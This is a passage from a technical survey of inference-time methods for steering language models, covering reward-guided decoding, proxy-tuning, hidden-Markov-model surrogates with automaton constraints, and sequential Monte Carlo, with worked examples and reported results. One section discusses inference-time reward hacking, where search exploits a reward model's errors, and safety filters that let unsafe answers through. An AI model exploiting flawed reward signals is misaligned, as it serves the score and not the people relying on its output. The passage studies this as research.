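The guide can be trained with FUDGE's method, in which the base model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the guide learns to predict the final score from every prefix by minimising the squared error. The other method, CD-Q, uses NADO's consistency condition to set the training targets, with the reward itself as the target at the end of the text. CD-Q can therefore learn from existing text as well as fresh samples.

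The guide can then steer individual tokens or blocks of tokens. For individual tokens, it multiplies the probability of each candidate by $e^{V/\beta}$. For blocks, the base model writes $K$ alternative continuations of $M$ tokens, the program keeps the one with the highest guide score, and the process repeats from there. Best-of-N sampling is the case in which each block is a whole answer.

Mudgal and colleagues first tested this with reply length as the reward, since length is easy to measure accurately. Choosing among 6 blocks at a time with CD-Q produced replies about as long as those from best-of-50, with a similar KL divergence from the base model. Per-token control also gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than DPO.

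The results were weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness. Per-token control added little. Choosing blocks helped substantially and did much better than PPO, but it didn't match best-of-N. On held-out pairs of complete answers, the guides agreed with the human preference 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. This gap probably explains part of the shortfall, because best-of-N ranks finished answers with the reward model itself. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off than 32-token blocks, the longest that Mudgal and colleagues tried.

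Without being retrained, the guide steered two other base models, both versions of PaLM 2, about as well as best-of-N did. It also worked on a model already fine-tuned with DPO, where 8 alternatives per block gave roughly the result that took 32 without DPO.

### Scoring each candidate token

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) trains a guide on text that people have rated, such as two million comments with toxicity scores between 0 and 1. The guide, a fine-tuned GPT-2 small, predicts the final rating from every prefix, and the training loss gives later prefixes more weight. At each step, the program appends each of the base model's $k$ most probable tokens to the text and scores each result with the guide. It then multiplies each token's probability by $e^{w\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the score and $w$ sets the guide's strength.

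The guide reads from left to right, so it can store its calculations for the earlier text and process only the new token. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, this method gave a better trade-off between toxicity and fluency than GeDi and DExperts, and lower toxicity than methods that retrained the base model. The same small guide also reduced the toxicity of the much larger LLaMA models.

*ARGS*, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), applies an ordinary reward model, trained on pairs of complete answers, to unfinished answers without training it on prefixes. For each of the 10 most probable next tokens, the program appends the token to the text, runs the reward model, and adds $w$ times the reward to the base model's score. It then picks the token with the highest total or samples from the candidates.

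ARGS uses a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset with 112,000 training pairs in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless response. With a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as the base model, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding. GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer as better or equal in 64% of comparisons with greedy decoding and in 54% to 55% of comparisons with top-k and top-p sampling. The latter result is close to parity because ties count in favour of ARGS.

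ARGS also matched fine-tuning on a small model, OPT-1.3b, with an average reward of 5.98 compared with 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. This measure favours ARGS, because ARGS uses a reward model at every token and the final score also comes from a reward model.

### Reward models that misjudge unfinished answers

An ordinary reward model is trained only on complete answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can therefore give an unfinished answer any score. For example, a model that scores every unfinished answer 0 and every complete answer correctly has a perfect training loss. With that model, ARGS would follow the base model's probabilities until the last token.

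The proof shows that the loss allows arbitrary scores for partial answers, but a real network may still generalise sensibly from complete answers to partial ones. ARGS improved on greedy decoding, which it could not have done with arbitrary scores. However, a low training loss does not guarantee that the partial scores are useful, so a reward model that ranks complete answers well could be a poor guide.

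Rashid and colleagues propose training the guide on prefixes. For every length, they cut both answers in a pair to that length and label the beginning of the preferred answer as preferred. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that the first will continue into the preferred answer. In experiments with two language models and three datasets, this guide beat ARGS and Controlled Decoding and performed about as well as PPO and DPO.

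The remedy has two limits. Its probabilities describe how the answers in the dataset continue, which may differ from how the base model would continue. FUDGE's formality guide had the same mismatch. Rashid and colleagues also prove that the resulting next-token rule is a ratio of two reward-tilted distributions, one for texts of the current length and one for texts a token shorter. This rule doesn't reproduce the target for complete answers.

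### GenARM: a language model as the reward model

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the reward from token-level scores. Their guide is a language model $\pi_r$, and the reward of an answer is the log-probability that the guide gives it:

$$r(x) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

They train it on the usual preference pairs with the usual loss, so that the sum is higher for the preferred answer. At each token, the program combines the two models' distributions:

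$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; \pi_r(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

One run of each model is enough, because the guide scores the whole vocabulary at once.

Xu and colleagues prove that any reward for complete answers can be turned into a log-probability by subtracting a constant that depends only on the prompt. This changes neither the preferences between answers nor the target distribution, so requiring the reward to be a log-probability does not limit which preferences it can express. However, the program rescales the products at every token, as masking does, so its outputs may not follow the target distribution exactly even if the rewards are correct.

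On HH-RLHF with a LLaMA-7B base model, GPT-4 compared several guided models with a version that DPO had fine-tuned:

| Method | Better than DPO | Tie | Worse than DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

Transfer-Q generates 20 more tokens after each of 10 candidates and scores the results with an ordinary reward model. CARDS generates short segments and uses the same kind of model to decide which to keep. GenARM was the only method to match DPO, and it beat ARGS 65% to 26% in a direct comparison. These results support Rashid and colleagues' objection, though training the reward model differently changes more than how it scores partial answers. Xu and colleagues also found that ARGS often produced gibberish in longer responses.

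A small guide can steer a much larger model. In an experiment with Tulu2 models, a trained 7-billion-parameter guide was applied to a 70-billion-parameter base model. On the 805 AlpacaEval 2 instructions, this recovered more than 70% of the improvement from fine-tuning the large model with DPO. It also beat best-of-16 with a reward model the same size as the guide.

Later work keeps this design and varies how the guide learns or combines rewards. *LLMdoctor* (2026) derives token-level rewards from differences in the large model's behaviour on preference data, then trains a small model on them. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend GenARM to several rewards at once.

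### A tuned and an untuned model as a ready-made guide

Developers often publish a small language model both before and after fine-tuning, and such a pair already contains a reward. Rearranging the formula for the reward-tilted distribution gives

$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^{*}(x)}{p(x)} + \beta \log Z_r$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's ranks answers by reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, point out that the ratio can also score a partial answer. As in NADO's rule, the intermediate future terms cancel, so the ratio for a partial text is its future term divided by the value at the start. The two models therefore need no separate training to score partial texts, but the scores are based on how the small model would finish the text, and the large model may finish it differently.

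In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) introduce proxy-tuning, which uses such a pair in the DExperts formula, with the tuned model as the expert, the untuned one as the anti-expert and a strength of 1. Their main test steers the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned version.

| Model | Instructions (win rate) | School maths | Toxic outputs | Truthful and informative |
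|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untuned | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 53.9% |
| 7B chat model alone | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 81.3% |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 85.1% |
| 70B chat model | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 79.6% |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned large model and its chat version, but in maths it closed only 53%. The small chat model alone achieved much of the gain in instruction following and safety. Fine-tuning the small model specifically on maths worked better, raising the proxy-tuned 70B model's score to 53.9%, compared with 40.6% for the small model and 67.9% for a large model with the same fine-tuning.

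The large base model helped less with programming. With a code-tuned 7B model as the expert, the proxy-tuned 70B model solved 70.7% of the problems in one benchmark and 50.6% in another, while the expert alone solved 68.9% and 53.6%. Proxy-tuning seems to transfer style and behaviour better than specialised skill. This fits the token-level analysis by Liu and colleagues, who found the largest changes in stylistic and reasoning words.

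The formula multiplies probabilities token by token, so all three models need the same vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining the models' predictions for bytes, the units in which computers store text. With this method, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 models steered Llama-3.1-8B, and the combined system consistently beat both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

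Zhou and colleagues avoid the vocabulary problem by scoring chunks of text. In their beam search, the large model writes several possible next chunks for each partial answer, and the search ranks the results by the pair's log-ratio and keeps the best few. Using a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, they raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.4% to 37.9%. The small models' own win rates were about 10%, so a guide can improve a model that is clearly better at the task.

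### Newer base models and safety

Wang and colleagues tested ARGS and Controlled Decoding on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with recent public reward models. On HH-RLHF, ARGS raised Qwen's average reward from 2.76 to 3.23 and Llama's from −0.24 to 1.87. Controlled Decoding raised Qwen's to 3.09 but didn't improve Llama's. Controlled Decoding's guide, which was trained on prefixes, did worse here than ARGS's reward model, which had seen only complete answers. Reward-model scores are a lenient test for ARGS, but the result still suggests that a badly fitted prefix guide can be worse than an ordinary reward model applied to partial answers.

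They also argue against training the guide on the raw reward. In the political example, replacing the rewards 1 and 2 with 0 and 3 raises the probability of the neutral answer from 0.23 to 0.69. With only two answers, dividing $\beta$ by three has the same effect, so the example by itself doesn't justify a new method. The practical version uses ten sampled answers to set a threshold for each prompt, then gives answers above it a reward close to a fixed cap and answers below it a reward close to zero. GPT-4 rated the results as equal to or better than those of the unmodified guides in about 67% of comparisons.

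Safety applications often add a second score for harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) combines the reward and the harm score into one number and calibrates the balance between them, which earlier methods left to be tuned by hand. Token-level guides and best-of-N can both use the combined score.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, also attach a trained safety module to a fixed model. The module reads the base model's internal state, estimates how harmful the text is becoming, and inserts a few artificial tokens for the base model to attend to, instead of reweighting token probabilities. They trained it on texts and replies with safety labels. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it cut the attack success rate for Mistral-7B from 77.2% to 17.2%, compared with 38.8% for a safety instruction in the prompt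 and 35.5% for DPO applied through a small set of added weights. Across four models, the module reduced the rate by 72% to 80%, and it increased latency by 52% to 65% in a test on Llama-3.2-3B. Refusals of harmful requests rose to at least 75%, but HarmBench doesn't measure whether the module also made the models refuse harmless ones.

### When a higher reward means worse text

Every reward model is wrong about some texts, and a method that searches for high scores will tend to find the ones it overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most.

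Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that the 5% it scores highest are worthless. Suppose also that the true quality of every other answer equals its rank, from 0 for the worst to 0.95 for the best. A random answer then has an average quality of 0.45. Picking the highest-scored of 4 answers (best-of-4) raises the average to 0.62, but best-of-16 lowers it to 0.39 and best-of-50 to 0.07, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a worthless answer with a top score.

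Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under common conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as the strength of the optimisation increases. The proof covers both best-of-N and the reward-tilted distribution. They describe a decline in true reward as inevitable, but their theorem also allows the true reward to keep rising if the reward model is good enough. Because the average true reward cannot have several peaks, the best strength is easy to find.

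Their remedy is to hedge by stopping at the peak. This requires a one-time calibration on answers scored by both the reward model and a more trustworthy source, such as a stronger judge. Another way to hedge is soft best-of-N, which draws one of the $N$ answers at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, so a high score raises an answer's chances without guaranteeing its selection. In a simulation where the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen $\lambda$ improved the true reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-N from about 50 samples onwards. Khalaf and colleagues also observed the rise and fall with trained reward models, though these had only 44 million parameters and were much weaker than current ones.

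Token-level guides face the same problem and can move further from the base model. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 2.9 nats for 50 samples, but a token-level guide has no such limit because it can change the distribution at every step. Wang and colleagues report that guided decoding can reach a high reward while producing worse text, and that capping the reward reduces the problem. The cap works because it limits how far the reward can move the output distribution, but a plain cap also gives good and excellent answers the same score.

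The right weight for the guide varies by task. Khanov and colleagues chose a weight of 1.5 for ARGS on HH-RLHF. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) sets it to 1.0 on the same data and to 0.5 on two safety benchmarks and two question-answering benchmarks.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines best-of-N with an imperfect safety filter. Some unsafe answers pass the filter, and selecting for the highest reward can then make them more common in the final output.

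## Surrogate models that accept new constraints without retraining

NADO's keyword guide can accept a new list of words, but a rule about length or word order requires new labels and another round of training. A surrogate model needs training only once, to imitate the base model. A program can then compute the exact probability, under the surrogate, that the finished text will satisfy whatever constraint the user sets.

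Zhang and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with GeLaTo (Generating Language with Tractable Constraints), which can require the output to contain given words. Their Ctrl-G, published a year later, handles any constraint that a finite automaton can express. Both use a hidden Markov model as the surrogate.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) produces text by moving among a fixed set of hidden states. At each position it draws a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the previous state. It then draws a token, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The states have no labels, but one can think of each as a rough kind of situation, such as a cold scene or the middle of a verb phrase. A text $x$ and a sequence of hidden states $z$ have the joint probability

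$$p(x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid z_t)\;p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and, at the first position, $p(z_1 \mid z_0)$ means the probability of starting in state $z_1$.

Three tables therefore define the whole model: one for the starting state, one for the transitions between states and one for the tokens each state produces.

Many different state sequences can produce the same text, so the text's probability is a sum over all of them. The forward algorithm computes this sum without listing the sequences. For each hidden state, it stores the probability of generating the text so far and ending in that state, and it updates these probabilities with every new token.

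Given the current hidden state, what follows doesn't depend on the earlier text. A program can therefore merge all partial outputs that share a hidden state, which it can't do for a neural language model.

To train the surrogate, engineers sample texts from the base model and adjust the HMM's three tables to make those samples as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence of the base model from the HMM. GeLaTo used an HMM with 4,096 hidden states, trained on 32-token samples from a fine-tuned GPT-2-large, with 200,000 new samples in each of 40 training rounds. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 variant, Ctrl-G used an HMM with 32,768 hidden states, trained on five million samples. This HMM's transition table alone has about a billion entries, and the whole model has about two billion parameters.

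An HMM of this kind covers a fixed number of positions. Shorter texts end with padding, and the tables allow only padding after an end marker. The length limit is therefore built into the calculation.

### The Ctrl-G algorithm

Once the surrogate exists, Ctrl-G handles a request in three steps.

1. **Build an automaton for the constraint.** If the text must contain "gets cold", three states are enough. The first means that no part of the phrase is in progress, the second that the last word was "gets", and the third that the full phrase has appeared. Standard string-matching algorithms build such automata automatically, and others combine them with "and", "or" and "not".
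2. **Work backwards from the length limit.** For every position, hidden state $z$ and automaton state $s$, the program computes the chance that the finished text will be accepted.
3. **Generate from left to right.** For each candidate token, the program looks up the new automaton state and multiplies the base model's probability by the surrogate's estimate of future satisfaction. It rescales the products, samples a token and repeats.

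The second step makes the exact calculation possible. Let $B_t(z,s)$ be the chance of acceptance after $t$ tokens, and let $\delta(s,x)$ be the automaton's next state after token $x$. At the length limit $n$, $B_n(z,s)$ is 1 if $s$ is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Earlier values follow from later ones:

$$B_t(z,s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{x} p(x \mid z')\; B_{t+1}\big(z', \delta(s,x)\big)$$

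The program groups tokens that cause the same transition, so the total work grows as $nmh^2$ for $n$ positions, $m$ automaton transitions and $h$ hidden states. None of these values depends on the text that the base model will write, so the program computes them once per request. During generation, the forward algorithm gives the probability of each hidden state given the text so far, and the future-satisfaction estimate is the average of $B$ under those probabilities:

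$$p_{\text{HMM}}(\alpha \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x_{\le t})\; B_t(z, s_t)$$

### An example with two hidden states

Take three-word stories that must contain "snow", and an HMM whose two hidden states behave like a warm scene and a cold one. It starts in either state with probability 0.5 and stays in the same state 90% of the time. The states produce words with these probabilities:

| Hidden state | summer | winter | snow | sunshine |
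|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cold | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The automaton has two states, "missing" and "found". Once it is in "found", the chance of acceptance is 1. While "snow" is missing, the backward calculation gives:

| Words left | From warm | From cold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.66 |

With one word left, a warm scene can produce "snow" only by turning cold (0.1) and then producing the word (0.5), which gives a chance of 0.05. With two words left, it stays warm 90% of the time and then has that same 0.05 chance. The other 10% of the time it turns cold, where it either produces "snow" at once (0.5) or has a 0.45 chance of producing it as the last word. The total is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.45)$, or about 0.12.

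If the first word is "summer", the forward algorithm computes a 0.8 probability of a warm scene, so the estimate is $0.8 \times 0.12 + 0.2 \times 0.66$, or about 0.23. After "winter", the two weights swap and the estimate is 0.55. Suppose the base model gives "summer" a probability of 0.6 and "winter" 0.4, as in the earlier examples. Multiplying each probability by its estimate and rescaling raises "winter" to 0.62.

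Suppose the story has one word left and "snow" has not yet appeared. Only "snow" leads to acceptance, so the surrogate's estimate is 1 for that word and exactly 0 for all others. The program writes "snow" even if the base model gives it a probability of 0.01. In the same position, a neural guide that estimated 0.98 for "snow" and 0.02 for every other word failed about two times in three.

### What is guaranteed and what is approximate

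The zero probabilities come from the automaton, so they don't depend on how well the surrogate imitates the base model. The output will meet the constraint as long as the surrogate gives some probability to texts that meet it within the length limit.

The distribution over valid texts is not guaranteed to be correct. With the base model's probabilities from the original snow example, 87% of the constrained stories should start with "winter", but only 62% do with this crude surrogate. Every story still mentions snow, but summer stories appear about three times as often as they should, and many of them have to end with "snow" whether or not it fits.

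Replacing every non-zero estimate with 1 would turn Ctrl-G into the length-aware mask described earlier. Zhang and colleagues show the difference with a sentence that must end in "in the park". A masking library produced "an heavily secured.in the park", attaching the phrase to unrelated text, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

Using the HMM's estimate in place of the base model's also needs a justification, since HMMs write poor text on their own. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two models differ mainly in writing quality and that, given the text so far, quality is independent of whether the constraint will be met. This is plausible for a required word if the base model hasn't been told about it. The assumption fails when the prompt already asks for the word, because the base model's probabilities then favour continuations that contain it, and multiplying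 by the HMM's estimate favours them a second time.

For that case, GeLaTo uses a weighted geometric mean of the base model's next-token distribution and the surrogate's constrained one. Giving the surrogate a weight of 0.3 worked best, and any weight from 0.1 to 0.8 beat the earlier methods. Tokens that the surrogate gives zero probability still have zero probability after averaging, so the constraint is still guaranteed to hold. This case is the more relevant one today because users of current chat models normally state the constraint in the prompt.

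### Using one surrogate for different tasks

The constraint enters only through the automaton, so the same surrogate can serve different tasks. Ctrl-G fills gaps in a story by requiring the remaining fragments to appear in order. To insert a passage into a document, it gives the base model only the text before the gap and makes the text after the gap part of the constraint. The surrogate then has to steer the passage towards that later text.

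Zhang and colleagues compared Ctrl-G, using GPT-2 small as its base model, with a model trained specifically to fill gaps in text. With 13% of the characters missing, close to what the specialised model had seen in training, both systems produced stories about equally similar to the originals (BLEU scores of 85.4 for Ctrl-G and 85.2 for the specialised model). With 40% missing, Ctrl-G scored higher (57.2 against 53.8), even though neither its base model nor its surrogate had been trained to fill gaps.

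They also tried using a constraint as a substitute for careful reasoning. On 293 of 1,319 school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's working left out at least one number from the question. Requiring the working to include every number raised accuracy on those problems from 24.9% to 28.3%, with a majority vote over 16 answers. The gain is small, which is expected because the rule makes the model mention each number but doesn't ensure that it uses the number correctly.

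Qualities such as safety can't be expressed as an automaton, so *TRACE Back from the Future* keeps the HMM but replaces the automaton with a classifier that scores each token separately. These scores can be combined within the same backward calculation, which lets the program compute the expected score over all the surrogate's continuations. The output is no longer guaranteed to have the desired quality, because that now depends on the classifier's accuracy.

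### Does better imitation produce better text?

Zhang and colleagues saved GeLaTo's HMM at different stages of training and generated CommonGen sentences with each version. As training went on, the HMM gave higher probability to the base model's samples, and the sentences' BLEU scores rose. All the versions came from a single training run, so this is only a correlation, but it is what the theory predicts.

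Yidou-Weng and colleagues found that these imitations can miss the effect of a single word. When they replaced "coach" with "employee" in the opening "they fired the coach after just one", the predictions of an HMM trained on GPT-2-large hardly changed, although "season" and "game" should be much more likely for a coach.

Part of the problem is that an HMM carries information about earlier text only in its current hidden state. The information shared between past and future text therefore can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, which is 12 bits for 4,096 states and 15 bits for 32,768. Even 15 bits are too few to identify one token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

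Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA) makes better use of those bits. A small trained layer reads the base model's internal representation of the text and predicts the HMM's current hidden state. An ordinary HMM then models the rest of the text from that state. The HMM stays the same for every text, so the program can reuse the backward values. If a network produced a new HMM for each partial text, the program would have to redo the backward calculation at every step.

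LTLA reduced the surrogate's perplexity on the base model's continuations by 10% to 15%, and by 60% for the next token. The 60% reduction matters less than it seems to, because the base model already supplies the next-token probabilities during generation. On CommonGen, BLEU rose from 0.290 with a plain HMM to 0.321 with LTLA, and both systems met every constraint. But the plain HMM's scores match those published for GeLaTo, so the two systems may differ in more than the new layer. Ctrl-G's plain HMM, which has eight times as many states as GeLaTo's, had already reached 0.315.

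Better imitation made almost no difference to toxicity. With a word-by-word toxicity classifier, a plain HMM cut GPT-2-large's average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.016, and LTLA cut it to 0.015. Dang and colleagues used surrogates inside a particle method for function calls and found that a 16,384-state HMM was more accurate than a 1,024-state one by 0.6 points with two particles and 0.1 points with sixteen. Imitation quality seems to matter most when the surrogate has to produce natural prose without another correction method.

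### Nondeterministic automata

Ctrl-G requires a deterministic automaton, in which the current state and the next token determine exactly one next state. Some simple rules make such an automaton enormous. For example, a rule that the tenth token from the end must be a keyword requires about a thousand states, because the text could end at any point and the automaton must always record which of the last ten tokens were keywords. The same rule for the thirtieth token from the end requires about a billion states.

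A nondeterministic automaton can have several next states for the same token, and it accepts a text if any path leads to an accepting state. At each keyword, one path continues past it and another starts counting the remaining tokens, so the number of states grows only in proportion to the distance from the end. Dang and colleagues report that a nondeterministic automaton for SQL had about 32,000 states, but their computer ran out of memory when building the deterministic version.

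They turn each transition of such an automaton into a hidden state of a second HMM, then multiply that HMM with the surrogate to get one larger HMM. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) also treats an automaton as an HMM, but for models that fill in blanks in any order.

Nondeterministic automata can cause double counting. For example, an automaton for "contains snow" might be able to either count or ignore each mention. A story with three mentions then has three accepting paths, so the combined HMM gives it three times its proper weight. Dang and colleagues accept this error because their particle method corrects for it afterwards.

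*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) removes the double counting. Exact counting is #P-complete for nondeterministic automata, but an efficient randomised approximation exists. The program works backwards from the length limit and stores random samples of valid endings for each pair of automaton state and hidden state. When several paths lead to the same ending, the program uses a fixed ordering of the states to choose which copy to keep, so each ending counts once. It then estimates the future-satisfaction probability from the number of samples kept, adjusted for the sampling rate.

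For any given text, the estimates stay within a chosen relative error $\varepsilon$ of the exact HMM values with high probability. Sun and Meel also bound the total variation distance between the resulting output distribution and exact HMM guidance by $n\varepsilon$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts, so it cannot exceed 1. With their settings of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a maximum of $n = 64$ tokens, the bound is 6.4, which gives no information. The estimates were much more accurate in practice, with a worst relative error of about 0.3% in the 232 test cases where they could compute the exact values. Sun and Meel acknowledge that these results do not cover the difference between the HMM and the base model.

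Their tests used 500 constraints from families that require large deterministic automata. With Gemma-4-E2B as the base model, the new method met all 500, while Ctrl-G finished only 217 within the 256-second limit. A masking system also met all 500, but its text was often poor. In one case it repeated "end" 46 times before adding the required word near the length limit. A language model graded the outputs from 1 to 4, giving masking an average of 1.84 and the new method 2.48.

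Ctrl-G scored 2.71 on the cases it finished. Sun and Meel attribute this to its exact calculation, but errors of 0.3% seem too small to explain the gap. A more likely reason is that Ctrl-G's average covers only the constraints with smaller automata, which may also be easier to write for.

### Nested structure

A length limit also limits how deeply brackets can nest, so a finite automaton could keep track of them. But with several kinds of bracket, it would need a separate state for each possible sequence of open brackets. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) instead uses a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the top of the stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears. Deterministic pushdown automata can handle the grammars of JSON, SQL and many programming languages.

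The calculation uses the fact that the top bracket must close before the one below it. The program first builds a table of the probabilities that a single stack item clears after exactly $u$ tokens and leaves the HMM in a given hidden state. For a stack of three open brackets, it combines these entries over every way of dividing the remaining tokens among the three. The amount of computation grows polynomially with length because the program never lists whole stacks.

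So far this is a result about algorithms. Scribner and colleagues checked it on balanced brackets of one kind, using sequences of up to ten tokens and random two-state HMMs, and it agreed with brute-force calculation. They also report that Ctrl-G's computation grew exponentially on the same task, but this comparison is unfair to Ctrl-G. With one kind of bracket, an automaton only has to count how many are open, so it needs roughly half as many states as there are tokens. The growth came from giving Ctrl-G a state for every possible stack. The advantage would be real with two or more kinds of bracket, because their order then matters.

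Applying the method to a language model also requires matching the grammar's symbols to the model's tokens. For example, many tokenizers merge a space with the word after it, while a grammar may treat them as separate symbols. Scribner and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Meta-Ctrl and rare actions

*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies Ctrl-G to plans for household robots. A plan has to be valid JSON with real action names, and it has to be physically possible. For instance, a robot can't put plates into a closed dishwasher. A single automaton enforcing both requirements would need about 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task, because it would have to combine every stage of the formatting with every state of the room.

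Meta-Ctrl keeps the two apart. One automaton reads tokens and checks the format, written $\gamma$. The other reads whole actions, such as OPEN(dishwasher), and checks the preconditions and the goal, written $\beta$. Each has its own HMM. While the base model is partway through writing an action, the program sums over the actions $a$ that it might turn out to be:

$$p(\gamma, \beta \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid x_{\le t})\; p(\gamma \mid x_{\le t}, a)\; p(\beta \mid \text{past actions}, a)$$

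This takes 1.6 gigabytes. The split is exact as long as each sequence of actions corresponds to only one token sequence, which the format automaton enforces. The probabilities are still the surrogates' estimates.

The guarantee covers only the rules that someone has encoded. In the VirtualHome simulator, the prompts describe each object's properties, and these descriptions supplied 82% of the automaton's preconditions. Llama 3 8B's task success in writing action sequences rose from 21.3% to 90.4%. In the BEHAVIOR simulator, the prompts supplied only 24%, and the researchers filled in the rest from a public database of objects and a few general rules. There, 89% of the plans ran to completion, but only 34% achieved the goal. The added rules also rejected 17% of the benchmark's own reference plans.

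Yidou-Weng and colleagues then kept the automata fixed and changed only the look-ahead. They compared the trained surrogate with a mask and with an untrained, uniform surrogate, in which every action is equally likely. They also searched the automaton without a language model. The table gives task success for action sequences and for lists of subgoals.

| Method | VirtualHome actions | VirtualHome subgoals | BEHAVIOR actions | BEHAVIOR subgoals |
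|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 21.3% | 48.8% | 10% | 22% |
| Search, no language model | 83.8% | 72.5% | 31% | 52% |
| Mask | 81.7% | 88.7% | 33% | 38% |
| Uniform surrogate | 90.7% | 88.4% | 36% | 41% |
| Trained surrogate | 90.4% | 89.9% | 34% | 36% |

Most of the improvement came from the automata, and for BEHAVIOR subgoals the search without a language model did best. Look-ahead added nine points over the mask for VirtualHome actions but little elsewhere. Training the surrogate raised task success only for VirtualHome subgoals and lowered it slightly in the other three tests. Each BEHAVIOR test had just 100 tasks, so a two-point gap is two tasks. The trained surrogate had one clear advantage: 66% of its BEHAVIOR subgoal plans ran to completion, compared with 59% for the uniform one.

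The researchers trace the losses to actions that a task requires but the base model almost never writes. SLEEP and PLUGIN never occurred in about 100 million sampled tokens. A surrogate that imitates the base model faithfully gives such actions almost no probability, so it penalises steps that the constraint requires, a bias that the uniform surrogate doesn't have.

Imitating the base model more closely can't fix this, because the base model itself rarely produces these actions. Sampling the training texts at a higher temperature made them far more varied, but the missing actions still didn't appear. The surrogate trained on those texts did better on BEHAVIOR subgoals, at 42%, and slightly worse on the other three tests. In theory, a surrogate should match the base model's own distribution over valid outputs, which is the wrong target when the base model tends to produce poor outputs and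 the user mainly wants the task done.

A uniform surrogate also removes the need to train a new HMM for each base model. Yidou-Weng and colleagues moved the system to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B by changing fewer than 100 lines of code. Success on VirtualHome actions rose from 50.8% to 90.7% with Qwen3-8B and from 47.5% to 89.4% with Gemma-3-12B. This works for plans because the automaton contains most of the information about which actions lead to the goal. In the snow example, a uniform surrogate would give the same estimate after "summer" as after "winter", so only a trained surrogate could steer the base model toward the better opening.

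## Using search to correct an imperfect guide

When a guide steers a single text, the program can't undo the guide's mistakes, such as the two-state surrogate's tendency to open too many stories with "summer". Search can repair errors like this because it keeps several partial outputs at once, or goes back to an earlier one, so later tokens can still change which opening the program chooses.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

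Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) grows several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. At every token the program does three things:

1. It proposes a next token for each particle by drawing from some distribution $q$. This can be the base model's own distribution, a masked version of it or a guided one.
2. It reweights each particle by how promising the longer text is, and corrects for any difference between $q$ and the base model.
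3. It resamples, which means drawing a new set of particles from the old one with probabilities proportional to the weights. This copies promising particles and drops most of the others.

If $g$ is the guide's estimate of future satisfaction, the weight is

$$w_t = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \cdot \frac{g(x_{\le t})}{g(x_{<t})}$$

For a finished text, the program replaces $g$ with the real check, so an invalid text gets a weight of zero.

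Suppose we run two particles through the first word of the snow story, with the base model as the proposal and the exact success rates as the guide. One particle draws "summer" and the other draws "winter".

| Particle | Estimate before | Estimate after | Weight | Chance per draw when resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| summer | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| winter | 0.23 | 0.5 | 2.17 | 0.91 |

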